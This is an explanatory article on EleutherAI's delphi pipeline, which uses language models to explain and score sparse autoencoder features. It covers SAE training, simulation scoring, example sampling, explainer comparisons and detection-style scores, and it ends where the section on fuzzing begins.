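# EleutherAI's open pipeline for explaining and scoring sparse autoencoder features

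## Sparse features, and how explanations of them were first scored

Delphi is an open-source library from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that builds open language models and tools for studying them. It is used in interpretability, the part of AI research that tries to find out what goes on inside a neural network. Researchers start with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that splits a language model's internal activity into a very large number of units, called features. One language model, the explainer, then writes a short description of what each feature responds to, called an explanation. A second language model, the scorer, tests the explanation on text. The test produces a number, which researchers rely on because nobody can read through millions of explanations to judge their quality.

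### Neurons and what they respond to

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words; "don't" may be split into "don" and "'t". For each token, the model keeps a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers that each add something to it. This running vector is called the residual stream. Part of each layer is a block of neurons called the multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to it. The output for a given token is the neuron's activation on that token. GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, has 48 layers with 6,400 of these neurons each, or 307,200 in all.

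Some neurons stand for nearly one thing, but many others activate strongly in contexts with nothing obvious in common. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) gives the best-known explanation. A space with $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ directions at right angles to one another, but for far more that are almost at right angles. If most concepts are absent from most text, a network can store more concepts than it has neurons by representing each one as a direction across many neurons, with a little interference when two concepts occur together. Each neuron then contributes to many unrelated concepts, so the texts that activate it seem unrelated too.

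This is still a hypothesis about real language models. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) cite work in which polysemantic neurons arise even though there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. They also note that methods like the SAE can find interpretable features where there is no superposition.

### What a sparse autoencoder does

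An SAE is an attempt to find the directions without knowing beforehand what they stand for. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used a simple form of it. Take a vector $\mathbf{x}$ of activations from one place in the model, for one token. The SAE computes

$$\mathbf{c} = \mathrm{ReLU}(M\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = M^{T}\mathbf{c}.$$

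The matrix $M$ has one row per feature, usually many more rows than $\mathbf{x}$ has entries. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so every entry of $\mathbf{c}$ is zero or positive. These entries are the features' activations. The second equation rebuilds the original vector as a sum of the rows of $M$, each multiplied by its feature's activation. Training adjusts $M$ and $\mathbf{b}$ to make the following quantity small:

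$$\|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \alpha\|\mathbf{c}\|_1.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the feature activations, weighted by a constant $\alpha$, and it pushes most of them to zero. Cunningham and colleagues also fixed the length of each row of $M$, because otherwise training could shrink the penalty by making the rows longer and the activations smaller, without making the activations sparser. Later SAEs often enforce sparsity more directly, for instance by keeping only the $k$ largest activations on each token.

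The SAE produces many thousands of features, only a few dozen of which are active on any one token. They tend to respond to a narrower range of text than neurons do. For example, Cunningham and colleagues describe a feature that activates only on some apostrophes. The decomposition loses information. When the team replaced the activations in one layer of Pythia-70M, a small EleutherAI model, with the SAE's reconstruction of them, the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) rose from 25 to 40.

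In work on SAEs, "feature" usually means one unit of the SAE's hidden layer, whether or not anyone can say what the unit represents. Barez and colleagues use the word more strictly, for a structure in the activations that both predicts a concept and causally influences it. Each SAE feature has to be tested to see whether it meets this stricter definition.

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind delphi, used SAEs with 131,000 features for each of the 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B, a mid-sized Google model, or about 5.5 million features in total. At five minutes per feature, one person would need more than two hundred working years to label them. In 2024, one member of the EleutherAI team wrote thirty-five explanations to provide a human comparison.

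### Explain, then simulate

Language models were used to explain neurons before they were used to explain SAE features. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, published by OpenAI on 9 May 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues aimed to explain every neuron in GPT-2 XL, using GPT-4 both to write the explanations and to test them.

They first ran 64-token excerpts from GPT-2's training data through the model and recorded each neuron's activation on each token. (*The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, by Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), gives the number of excerpts as 60,000. *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), gives 50,000.) For a given neuron, they showed GPT-4 the five excerpts with the highest activations, with each token on its own line, followed by a tab and its activation. GPT-4 answered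 with a short phrase.

To test the phrase they gave it to GPT-4 afresh, along with other excerpts and without any activations, and had GPT-4 predict the neuron's activation on every token. They called this simulating the neuron. The score is the Pearson correlation between the true activations $a_i$ and the simulated ones $s_i$:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)(s_i - \bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^2 \,\sum_i (s_i - \bar s)^2}}.$$

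The score is 1 if the simulated values rise and fall exactly in proportion to the true ones, and around 0 if the two are unrelated.

A small example with invented numbers shows how this works. EleutherAI's July 2024 blog post discusses a feature that activates on the word "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". Suppose the explainer misses this condition and writes just "the word 'stop'", and the test text is "Don't stop at this stop".

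| Token | Don | 't | stop | at | this | stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True activation | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Simulated activation | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 |

The true values average 1.5 and the simulated values average 3. The products of their deviations from these averages at each token sum to 54. The squared deviations sum to 67.5 for the true values and 108 for the simulated ones, so $r = 54/\sqrt{67.5 \times 108} \approx 0.63$. If the explanation had included the condition, the simulated values would have been 9 on the first "stop" and 0 elsewhere, giving $r = 1$. A simulated 4 instead of 9 would also give $r = 1$, because the correlation does not depend on the scale of the predictions.

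The same bad explanation would score a perfect 1 on texts where "stop" always follows "don't" or "won't", because the simulated values would match the true ones on every token. This is likely enough if someone has picked the texts because the feature is strongly active there. EleutherAI made this complaint in the post, saying that simulation scoring is biased towards recall (catching the activations that are there) at the expense of precision (not predicting activations that aren't).

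### Which texts to test on

So the score depends heavily on the choice of texts. Random text is representative of what the model normally sees, but neurons activate strongly only now and then, so a small random sample may contain no strong activations and leave little to predict. Bills and colleagues therefore also reported a top-and-random score, for which the simulator gets some excerpts with very high activations and some random ones. Most later work that cites a simulation score means this one. As the example above shows, its drawback is that strongly activating texts are over-represented, so an explanation that fits them can score well while being wrong about everything else.

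### All at once, or one by one

The simulator can produce simulated activations in two ways. In the token-by-token version, it writes a number for each token in turn, as language models normally produce text. In the all-at-once version, which Bills and colleagues devised to save effort, the prompt already contains the whole text with a placeholder for each number. The simulator processes this prompt in a single pass, and the researcher reads off the probability it gives each possible number at each placeholder. The simulated activation is the average of the possible numbers, weighted by their probabilities. If the simulator gives 0 a probability of 0.7 and 10 a probability of 0.3, the simulated activation is 3.

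Paulo and colleagues count about 105,000 input tokens and 5 output tokens for scoring one feature on 100 texts with the all-at-once version, compared with 497,000 input tokens and 47,000 output tokens with the token-by-token version. Most of the input repeats the same instructions and worked examples, which a provider can store and reuse.

The all-at-once version needs the probabilities that a model assigns to positions inside its prompt, which companies that sell access to the strongest closed models do not provide. Cunningham and colleagues had GPT-4 write their explanations but used GPT-3.5 to simulate, because OpenAI's interface returned these probabilities only for the older model. Lee and colleagues did much the same. Simulation scores from different papers can therefore come from different simulators, and a good explanation may score poorly because a weaker simulator fails to make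 use of it.

### What the neuron study found

Bills and colleagues scored explanations for all 307,200 neurons. According to OpenAI's announcement of the work, also titled *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, the vast majority of explanations scored poorly. Just over 1,000 neurons, about one in three hundred, had explanations that scored 0.8 or more, and most of those neurons were "not very interesting". Atkinson and Feucht report an average top-and-random score of 0.147 in layer 10, with lower scores in deeper layers and in larger subject models. OpenAI also found that GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than people did, though Cunningham and colleagues interpret the same study as showing that GPT-4 was very close to the average human.

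A low score could mean that the explainer did badly or that the neuron has no short explanation. In one experiment, Bills and colleagues started from a random direction in layer 10, had GPT-4 explain it and simulate its activations, adjusted the direction so that its activations agreed better with the simulated ones, and repeated the cycle. The resulting directions scored 0.718 on average, almost five times the average for the layer's neurons. That score is somewhat inflated because they tuned the directions on it, but the result suggests that the neurons themselves were a good part of the reason for the low scores.

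To test how far a high score could be trusted, Bills and colleagues checked the correlation against a more demanding measure, ablation scoring. They overwrote a neuron's activations inside GPT-2 with the simulated ones and measured how much the model's output changed, compared with overwriting them with the neuron's average. The correlation tracked ablation scoring reasonably well and took far less compute, so they mostly used the correlation. They also confirmed that people preferred the higher-scoring explanations.

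An outside audit, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023), found high error rates even for the explanations with the most confident scores. It treated each explanation as a claim that the neuron activates on all and only the strings that fit it. A test on strongly activating texts can easily miss strings that fit the explanation but don't activate the neuron, which this stricter reading counts as errors.

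### From neurons to SAE features

Explain-then-simulate works on any unit that has a number for every token, so it can be applied to SAE features as well as neurons. Features were also the more promising target, since the purpose of training an SAE is to get units that respond to one kind of thing. To prove their claim that features are easier to understand than neurons, the people who trained SAEs needed a measure that could cover thousands of units.

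Cunningham and colleagues, three of whom worked with EleutherAI, used the method almost unchanged. They ran 50,000 fragments of 64 tokens through the model and rescaled each feature's activations to whole numbers from 0 to 10. They showed GPT-4 five of the twenty fragments with the highest activations. GPT-3.5 then simulated the feature on five other top fragments and five random ones. Scores for the first five features in one layer of Pythia-70M included 0.55 for "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'", 0.19 for legal terms and court case references, and −0.11 for "actions performed by a subject or object". Averaged across 150 features per method, SAE features scored well above both individual coordinates of the residual stream and random directions. The advantage shrank in deeper layers and had almost vanished by the last. On random fragments alone, all scores were much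 lower, but SAE features still scored highest.

The method worked well enough on features to rank different kinds of units, but reliably scoring every feature in a large SAE was harder for two reasons.

One problem was the length of the prompts. Lee and colleagues found that listing tokens and activations line by line takes about four times as many tokens as the text itself, and that the average prompt for a single explanation was 2,338 tokens long. They reduced this to 959 by showing the plain text followed by a list of the most active tokens, with no significant loss of quality when GPT-4 was the explainer. This shortened the prompts for writing explanations, but scoring them by simulation still required a prediction for every token. In EleutherAI's measurements, scoring a feature on just five texts took about 24,000 prompt tokens and 1,600 output tokens. The team estimated that explaining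 and scoring 1.5 million GPT-2 features with earlier methods would cost roughly $200,000.

The other reason follows from the first, because simulation was so expensive that researchers tested each feature on very few texts. Cunningham and colleagues used ten fragments, or 640 tokens, per feature. SAE features are too sparse for so small a sample. Paulo and colleagues say that the contexts that activate a feature make up less than 0.01 per cent of the relevant text. Even at one text in ten thousand, a sample of ten random texts would include an activating context only about once in a thousand tries. Cunningham and colleagues got round this by requiring that a feature's activation vary within each random fragment, so even the random half of the test consisted of texts where the feature was active somewhere. Their score therefore could not show whether an explanation also fitted text on which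 the feature stays at zero, which is nearly all text.

### The EleutherAI project

EleutherAI replaced the token-by-token prediction with simpler questions that a scorer can answer for many more texts. The group described its first results in a blog post dated 30 July 2024 and released the code with it, under the name sae-auto-interp. Caden Juang wrote most of that code. Gonçalo Paulo, Alex Mallen, Juang and Nora Belrose followed with a paper in October 2024. Juang was affiliated with Northwestern University and the others with EleutherAI. The paper appeared in 2025 in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). By then the library had its present name, delphi, and the group had switched to "interpretation" from "explanation", the term used in its blog post and by Bills and colleagues.

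## How the pipeline collects examples and writes explanations

To explain a feature, a language model needs texts on which the feature is active. Paulo and colleagues collect these by running a large body of text through the model under study, with the SAE attached, and recording when each feature is active. From this record they choose examples of each feature to put in the explainer's prompt, and they keep others for scoring.

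### Recording activations

The text is a 10-million-token sample of RedPajama-v2, a public data set for training language models. The team split it into about 39,000 sequences of 256 tokens, each starting with a special beginning-of-text token. For the Gemma SAEs, they discarded the activations on this token because they had heard that the SAEs' developers had left it out of training.

Sparsity keeps the record manageable. In the Gemma 2 9B SAEs with 131,000 features, between 30 and 66 features are active on an average token, depending on the layer. Storing the value of every feature on every token would take 1.3 trillion numbers per layer. Delphi saves only the non-zero values and their locations, at most 660 million values per layer. According to EleutherAI's documentation, it also splits the files by feature, so a later step can load a few features without reading the rest.

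### Features that the sample misses

Ten million tokens do not provide enough examples of every feature. In the 131,000-feature Gemma SAEs, an average of 30 per cent of the features in a layer were active 200 times or fewer, and 15 per cent were never active. The explainer therefore has no examples for nearly 20,000 features per layer. It gets 40 examples of each feature, and the scorer, in the paper's main comparisons, gets another 100 activating ones, so a feature that is active on fewer than 200 tokens can easily have too few.

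How many features the sample misses depends on the text and on the length of the sequences:

| SAE | Text | Sequence length | Active about 200 times or fewer | Never active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 131,000 features | RedPajama-v2 | 256 tokens | 30% | 15% |
| 131,000 features | RedPajama-v2 | 1,024 tokens | not given | 5% |
| 131,000 features | The Pile | 256 tokens | 15% | 1% |
| 16,000 features | RedPajama-v2 | 256 tokens | about 10% | not given |

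The team used a version of the Pile, an older EleutherAI collection, with copyrighted material removed. This text is closer to the SAEs' training data, and nearly every feature is active somewhere in it. So most of the silent features respond to something that the RedPajama sample rarely or never contains. The SAEs were also trained on sequences of 1,024 tokens, and some features presumably need more preceding text than 256 tokens can provide. Paulo and colleagues take the smaller SAE's better coverage as a sign that the larger one has learned more features specific to its training data.

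The pipeline does not explain or score features that never activate, so they don't count towards an SAE's average score. Armaan used the pipeline to compare SAE designs in *deep sparse autoencoders yield interpretable features too*. The designs differed greatly in how many features never activated, which was one reason Armaan did not call any of them more interpretable than another. A commenter on the post wrote that delphi excluded such features "silently", though someone had just proposed a change that would log them more clearly.

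The choice of text matters much less for features that are active often enough. The median score on detection, where the scorer predicts whether a whole text activates the feature, was 0.74 with RedPajama and 0.76 with the Pile.

### What the explainer receives

For each feature, Paulo and colleagues select 40 examples of 32 tokens each. The active tokens can be anywhere in the example. This gives the explainer 1,280 tokens of text, four times as much as in OpenAI's neuron study.

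The format is different as well. Instead of OpenAI's one token per line, delphi's prompt has each example as running text, with double angle brackets around the active tokens and their strengths listed underneath. For the "stop" feature from the previous section, part of the prompt might look like this (the sentences are invented):

```
Example 1:  says the rain won't<< stop>> before Sunday, so the match
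Activations: (" stop", 9)

Example 2:  whatever happens, don't<< stop>> taking the tablets until
Activations: (" stop", 7)
```

Neighbouring active tokens share one pair of brackets. One of the prompt's own examples has brackets around "over the moon", followed by the strengths 5, 6 and 9 for the three tokens. The July 2024 version also had an option to mark only tokens whose activation exceeded a chosen fraction of the example's highest activation. EleutherAI added this for features that activate on a large share of tokens, where marking every active token would hide the important ones.

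The prompt opens with instructions to describe briefly what the examples have in common. The explainer may ignore uninformative examples. It must not mention the brackets or list several possible explanations, and it must put its answer on the last line after a fixed label. A few solved cases follow. One includes the phrase "over the moon", and its sample answer is that the feature responds to common idioms in text with a positive sentiment.

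The explainer is Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta. The team ran it compressed to four bits per weight to save memory.

EleutherAI also tried adding to the explainer's prompt. One version asked for a chain of thought, in which the model listed up to five of the marked words, looked for a pattern in them and described the surrounding text before giving an explanation. Another version included the tokens that the feature makes more likely as the model's next word. These can be computed without running any text, by multiplying the feature's output direction $W_D[f]$ by $W_U$, the matrix that the model uses to turn its final vector into scores for each possible next token. The list can help when a feature's activating texts have nothing obvious in common. On average, though, the extra information brought no significant improvement in the July 2024 experiments. EleutherAI's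 interpretation was that the models "overthink" and focus on irrelevant details, which makes their explanations vague.

### What a 32-token example leaves out

Each example is 32 tokens long, or about two sentences. If a feature responds to a surname only when the person's full name occurred a paragraph earlier, the examples will show the surname but not the full name. Paulo and colleagues expected their pipeline to do badly on features like this and left them for future work. Longer examples would have meant showing fewer of them or paying for a more capable explainer. The team also argued that scoring is cheap enough for researchers to filter out the resulting bad explanations, but doing so leaves those features unexplained.

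A short excerpt also doesn't show how far into the text it occurred, and some features are active at a certain position whatever the words are. EleutherAI looked for these features in GPT-2 by measuring how much information a token's position gives about whether a feature is active. Such features were more common in the early layers, but never made up more than 0.1 per cent of a layer's features.

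Other features, at the opposite extreme, respond to a particular token whatever surrounds it. To find them, EleutherAI selected features with at most 20 different tokens among the top 80 per cent of their activations. They then put each of those tokens into a string of 19 random ones and checked whether the feature was still active. In a sample of 1,000 GPT-2 features, a substantial portion of those in the early layers passed this test. A list of tokens may describe such a feature as well as an explanation would, and the team suggested filtering out these features before generating explanations.

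### How much the choices matter

Paulo and colleagues compared versions of the pipeline on more than 500 features. They tested each explanation on 100 activating and 100 non-activating examples. They drew ten of the activating examples from each decile of activation strength.

The table gives the median scores. In fuzzing, the scorer labels the marked tokens in a text as fitting the explanation or not. The embedding score uses a small model that turns texts into vectors, and measures whether activating texts lie closer to the explanation than other texts do. Chance is 0.5 for all three scores. The usual setup uses 40 examples of 32 tokens each, with activation strengths listed and no chain of thought.

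| Choice | Version | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of examples | Strongest only | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| | Random | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| | Equal numbers per quantile | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Number of examples | 10 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| | 20 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| | 40 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| | 60 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Length of examples | 16 tokens | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
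| | 32 tokens | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| | 64 tokens | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Prompt | Strengths listed | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| | No strengths | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| | Chain of thought | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Explainer | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| | Human | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.71 |

Most of these differences are small compared with the differences between features. In the usual setup, the middle half of the features score between 0.67 and 0.86 on fuzzing. With that much spread and 500 features, the random choice of features would shift a median by about 0.01, so gaps of that size mean very little. Gaps of 0.03 or more are probably real, at least for this text and this scorer. Scores also vary with the corpus, the random draw of examples and the wording of the explanation. *Building Fast, Evaluating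 Slow* (2026) examines each of these separately.

Going from 10 examples to 40 raises all three scores by 0.03 or 0.04, and going to 60 adds nothing. Listing the strengths makes almost no difference. Paulo and colleagues write in an appendix that chain of thought helps slightly, but the median fuzzing score is unchanged and the median detection and embedding scores are slightly lower with it. They left it out of their main experiments because it slows the explainer down a lot.

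They also concluded that the length of the examples hardly matters, although the detection score falls from 0.74 to 0.70 when the examples grow from 32 tokens to 64. This comparison doesn't show whether longer examples would help with long-range features, because a gain for a small group of features could easily leave the median over all features unchanged.

### Strong examples or examples of every strength

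Choosing which examples to show is harder, because the best choice varies from feature to feature. OpenAI had shown its explainer only the excerpts with the strongest activations. In 2023 Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic instead gave theirs 49 examples from different parts of the activation range, and Paulo and colleagues adopted the idea of sampling across the range.

Their appendix includes a feature for which using examples from the whole activation range works well. With only the strongest examples, the explainer produced an explanation about buffers, meaning things that separate or protect one thing from another, whether in a chemical reaction or in data processing. With examples from the whole range, the explanation also covered zones and cushions, as well as "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy", from the television show. The feature evidently responds, perhaps more weakly, to words that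 share little with "buffer" except their first four letters. The narrow explanation scored 0.80 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection, compared with 0.95 and 0.93 for the broader one.

For a second feature, by contrast, the strongest examples produced the better explanation. It described food, often leftovers, and people eating, serving or storing it, and it scored 0.89 on both fuzzing and detection. When weaker examples were mixed in to cover the whole range, the explainer missed this pattern and instead described tokens that come before or after prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity. That description fits nearly every English sentence, so it is useless for telling texts apart, and it scored 0.57 on fuzzing and 0.54 on detection.

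Paulo and colleagues describe the trade-off in terms of sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of activating examples that the scorer correctly accepts based on the explanation, and specificity is the share of non-activating examples that it correctly rejects. If there are equally many examples of both kinds, accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity. If the scorer used the narrow "buffer" explanation and rejected every non-activating text, its specificity would be 1. A detection score of 0.74 would then mean a sensitivity of 0.48, so the scorer would have missed about half of the texts on which the feature is active. A scorer that used the vague explanation of the food feature and accepted everything would have a sensitivity of 1, a specificity of 0 and an accuracy of 0.5.

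Across the whole test set, explanations written from the strongest examples had higher specificity and lower sensitivity. Sensitivity was lower on texts where the feature was only weakly active, however the examples were chosen, but it fell fastest for explanations written from the strongest examples. EleutherAI had already found much the same in July 2024 with GPT-2 features, when even a random draw from the 200 strongest examples gave explanations that were too narrow. Sampling by quantile instead of from the top raises scores by an average of 0.04 on fuzzing and 0.02 on detection. Broad sampling had a much larger effect on the two features above, raising the detection score of one by 0.19 and lowering that of the other by 0.35.

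The average gain also depends on how the test is set up. The test draws ten of its hundred activating examples from each decile, so weak activations count as much as strong ones. EleutherAI acknowledged in July 2024 that explanations should score higher when the explainer's and scorer's examples come from the same distribution. Paulo and colleagues point out that testing only on the strongest examples would not have revealed the weakness of the narrow explanations.

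Whether weak activations deserve this much weight depends on what the explanation is for. Predicting when the feature will be active requires knowing about "Buffy", but someone who wants to know which concept the feature represents may prefer the narrow explanation. EleutherAI noted that weak activations tend to have less to do with the "true" feature, especially in SAEs with fewer features.

Explanations written from the strongest examples get the highest embedding scores, with a median of 0.70 against 0.68 for quantiles and 0.66 for random sampling. Paulo and colleagues don't say why, but a likely reason is that this score depends on how similar the explanation is to the texts. "Descriptions of food" is close in meaning to a text about leftovers, whereas a list of several unrelated uses, or a remark about grammar, is not especially close to any text. The differences are small, but a researcher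 who tuned the pipeline on embedding scores alone would choose the sampling method that does worst on fuzzing and detection.

Later work has mostly kept the broad sampling. *DECODE* (2026), a study of how automated explanations fail, divided each feature's examples into four groups by strength and took five from each. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a mixture of up to ten of the strongest examples and five from each quarter of the range. This mixture should help with features like the one for food, since the explainer always gets several clear cases along with the weaker ones.

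### Which explainer to use

The biggest gap in the table is between Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, at 0.06 on fuzzing and 0.04 on detection. This result needs some caution because, in a separate comparison, the paper gives exactly the same medians and ranges on these two tests for Llama 8B as the *scorer*. That may be a coincidence, or somebody may have copied the numbers from one table to the other.

The gains seem to stop above 70B parameters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's strongest public model at the time, scored about the same as Llama 70B, though in July 2024 EleutherAI had found open models somewhat worse than Claude. Paulo and colleagues tuned their prompt on Llama, and they say Claude might have done better with a prompt tuned for it.

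Human explanations didn't score much better either. For 100 features, their medians were 0.75 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection. They did have the highest embedding score, and they scored 0.36 on simulation, compared with 0.30 for Claude and 0.29 for Llama 70B. This may mean that 70B models already explain features about as well as people do, or that the scores miss what makes human explanations better. EleutherAI leaned towards the second view in July 2024, writing that people don't always aim for high fuzzing and detection scores and that the explanations they find good might need other measures. A later result points more strongly to the same problem. In *automating interpretability with agents 2*, explanations by interpretability researchers scored 58 per cent, against 84 per cent for delphi's. Those researchers could test their own prompts and change the features' activations, so they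 may well have described things that the test doesn't cover.

All of these comparisons use models from 2024. Neuronpedia, a public website where researchers can look up SAE features and their explanations, has since added explanations from newer models. According to *SAEExplainer* (2026), the site's default explanations come from GPT-4o-mini, and it also offers some by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

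### Delphi's current options

Version 0.1.3 of delphi keeps much of the original setup, according to its documentation. The default explainer is still Llama 3.1 70B Instruct in four-bit form. EleutherAI recommends recording activations over at least 10 million tokens, and its examples still use sequences of 256 tokens. The default text is now the SmolLM2-135M-10B data set. Users can run the explainer on their own hardware or send the prompts to OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many companies. Besides SAEs, the library handles transcoders, which are similar networks trained to reproduce what a layer does to its input.

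The main addition is the contrastive explainer, which gets non-activating examples as well as activating ones. The original prompt contains only activating examples, so it doesn't show when the feature is inactive. From that prompt, the explainer could easily describe the "stop" feature as "the word 'stop'". A non-activating example that read "we made a stop at the bakery" would rule out that explanation. EleutherAI's sample settings allow up to 15 activating and 5 non-activating examples.

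This only works if the non-activating examples resemble the activating ones. Five random passages would almost certainly not contain "stop". Delphi therefore looks for hard negatives, non-activating texts that are similar to the activating ones. It turns both kinds of text into vectors with a small embedding model and uses FAISS, a library for fast similarity search, to find the non-activating texts closest to the activating ones. When a user chooses this source of examples, Delphi automatically switches on the contrastive explainer.

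*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* instead takes hard negatives from texts where the feature is inactive but another feature with a similar direction in the SAE is active. These texts can differ from those found by similarity of meaning. For the "stop" feature, an embedding model might return passages about quitting or pausing that don't contain the word, which wouldn't help correct the explanation "the word 'stop'". A neighbouring feature that responds to "stop" as a noun would supply passages that contain the word but don't activate the original feature.

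EleutherAI's documentation gives no scores for the contrastive explainer, and the results in the table above all come from the older prompt. The code for those experiments is on a separate branch of the project. The current version of delphi, run with its default settings, uses different text and possibly a different procedure from the paper's.

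## Four scores that test an explanation on text

Simulation scoring requires a model to predict how strongly a feature will activate on every token. Paulo and colleagues set an easier task. They think an explanation should work as a binary classifier, so that a reader who has only the explanation can sort texts into those that activate the feature and those that don't. Delphi has four scores of this kind. In detection and fuzzing, a language model answers yes or no about each text. Surprisal and embedding scoring produce a number for each text, and the score measures how well these numbers separate the two groups.

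Paulo and colleagues base their argument for this on sparsity. A typical SAE feature is zero on nearly every token, so most of the variation in its activation should be between zero and non-zero. They therefore expect a crude predictor to capture most of the variance if it gives the feature's average non-zero activation wherever the feature is active and zero everywhere else. They compare this to how statisticians model data with many zeros, using one model for whether a value is zero and another for its size when it isn't.

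### What a yes-or-no test leaves out

The claim about variance doesn't follow from sparsity alone, because it also depends on how much the non-zero activations differ from one another. Let $\pi$ be the share of tokens on which the feature is active, $\mu$ the mean of its non-zero activations, and $\kappa$ their standard deviation divided by $\mu$. The total variance is then $\pi\mu^2(1-\pi+\kappa^2)$. If the crude predictor is always right about where the feature is active, it captures $\pi\mu^2(1-\pi)$ of this, which is a share of

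$$r^2 = \frac{1-\pi}{1-\pi+\kappa^2}.$$

*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) proves this formula, as a correlation, for a feature active only on the middle token of each text, but the algebra is the same wherever the active tokens are.

For a sparse feature, $\pi$ is close to zero, so the share is close to $1/(1+\kappa^2)$. Making the feature ten times rarer hardly changes the share. If the feature has three non-zero activations of 7, 8 and 9, the crude predictor captures 99 per cent of the variance. If it instead has nine activations of 1 and one of 11, their mean is 2, their standard deviation is 3, and the predictor captures only 31 per cent. In general, the predictor captures more than half of a sparse feature's variance only if the standard deviation of the non-zero activations is smaller than their mean.

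A yes-or-no test ignores most of what there is to predict about a feature like the second one. It treats the activation of 11 and the activations of 1 as the same event, so an explanation scores no higher for describing what sets the strong case apart. Reporting accuracy separately for weak and strong activations, as Paulo and colleagues do for each decile, recovers part of this information. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) uses such a breakdown to compare SAEs with transcoders, and reports that explanations of transcoder features stay more accurate on weak activations. The breakdown still doesn't test whether someone could use an explanation to tell a weak activation from a strong one.

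### Balanced accuracy and AUROC

A yes-or-no test on $P$ activating and $N$ non-activating texts gives two counts of correct answers, $TP$ for the activating texts that the scorer accepted and $TN$ for the non-activating texts that it rejected. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two success rates:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{TP}{P} + \frac{TN}{N}\right).$$

The first fraction is the sensitivity and the second is the specificity. Averaging them matters when the groups differ in size. EleutherAI's July 2024 experiments used 50 activating texts and 20 non-activating ones for each feature. A scorer that labelled every text as activating would have been right 71 per cent of the time, but its balanced accuracy would have been 0.5, the same as random guessing. The later paper used groups of equal size, so its balanced accuracy equals ordinary accuracy.

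If the scorer gives each text a number instead of a yes or no, counting right and wrong answers requires a cut-off. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not need one. It is the probability that a randomly drawn activating text has a higher number than a randomly drawn non-activating one, with a tie counting as half. A value of 1 means every activating text ranks above every non-activating one, and 0.5 is again chance.

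### Detection

In detection, the scorer judges whole texts. Paulo and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B Instruct as the scorer, the same model that wrote the explanations. The prompt contains instructions, a few solved examples, the explanation and five texts in random order, with no marks showing where the feature is active. The scorer must return only a list of five ones and zeros. Each text has the same chance of activating the feature regardless of the other four, so the scorer can't work out any answer by elimination.

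In one of the solved cases, the explanation is about positions in American football, "specifically the tight end position", and the correct answer for the five texts is [1,0,0,0,1]. The first text is about the tight end Rob Gronkowski, but the last is about a tackle and a guard. A text about a defensive end gets a 0, as does one about the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings*. Tackle, guard and defensive end are all positions other than tight end, so it's hard to see what a scorer should learn from this about how literally to take an explanation. The instructions are also slightly off, since they call for a 0 "if the tokens are mislabeled", which makes sense for fuzzing but not for detection.

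The scorer writes only one digit per text, so researchers can test many texts from the whole range of activation strengths, as well as non-activating ones. In July 2024, EleutherAI drew five activating texts from each decile of activation strength and picked the non-activating ones at random. The explainer shouldn't have seen any of the test texts. But when Chen built test sets with a recent version of delphi's code, ten of the fifty test examples for each feature had also been in the explainer's prompt, because the code resets the random seed to the same value before each draw.

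Paulo and colleagues describe detection as more forgiving than simulation, because the scorer doesn't have to find the active token. If a feature is active on the names of football positions, the explanation "text about American football" would score very well on detection, even though it doesn't distinguish those names from words like "stadium" and "touchdown", on which the feature is inactive. This may not be a fault when a feature responds to a topic, since the exact tokens may then be of little interest.

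A yes or no also doesn't show how confident the scorer was. When the probabilities that the scorer assigned to "1" and "0" are available, Delphi can record them to distinguish a confident yes from a hesitant one. This makes it possible to compute an AUROC for detection and fuzzing too. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports detection as an AUROC, with one figure for random non-activating texts and another for harder ones.

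Other groups have changed the details of the scoring. *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the scorer up to eight texts at a time and takes activating texts only from the upper half of the activation range. Leaving out weak activations should raise the scores, since they are harder to recognise. The paper also discards a whole batch if the scorer's list is too short or unreadable.

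### Fuzzing, and the change in its negatives

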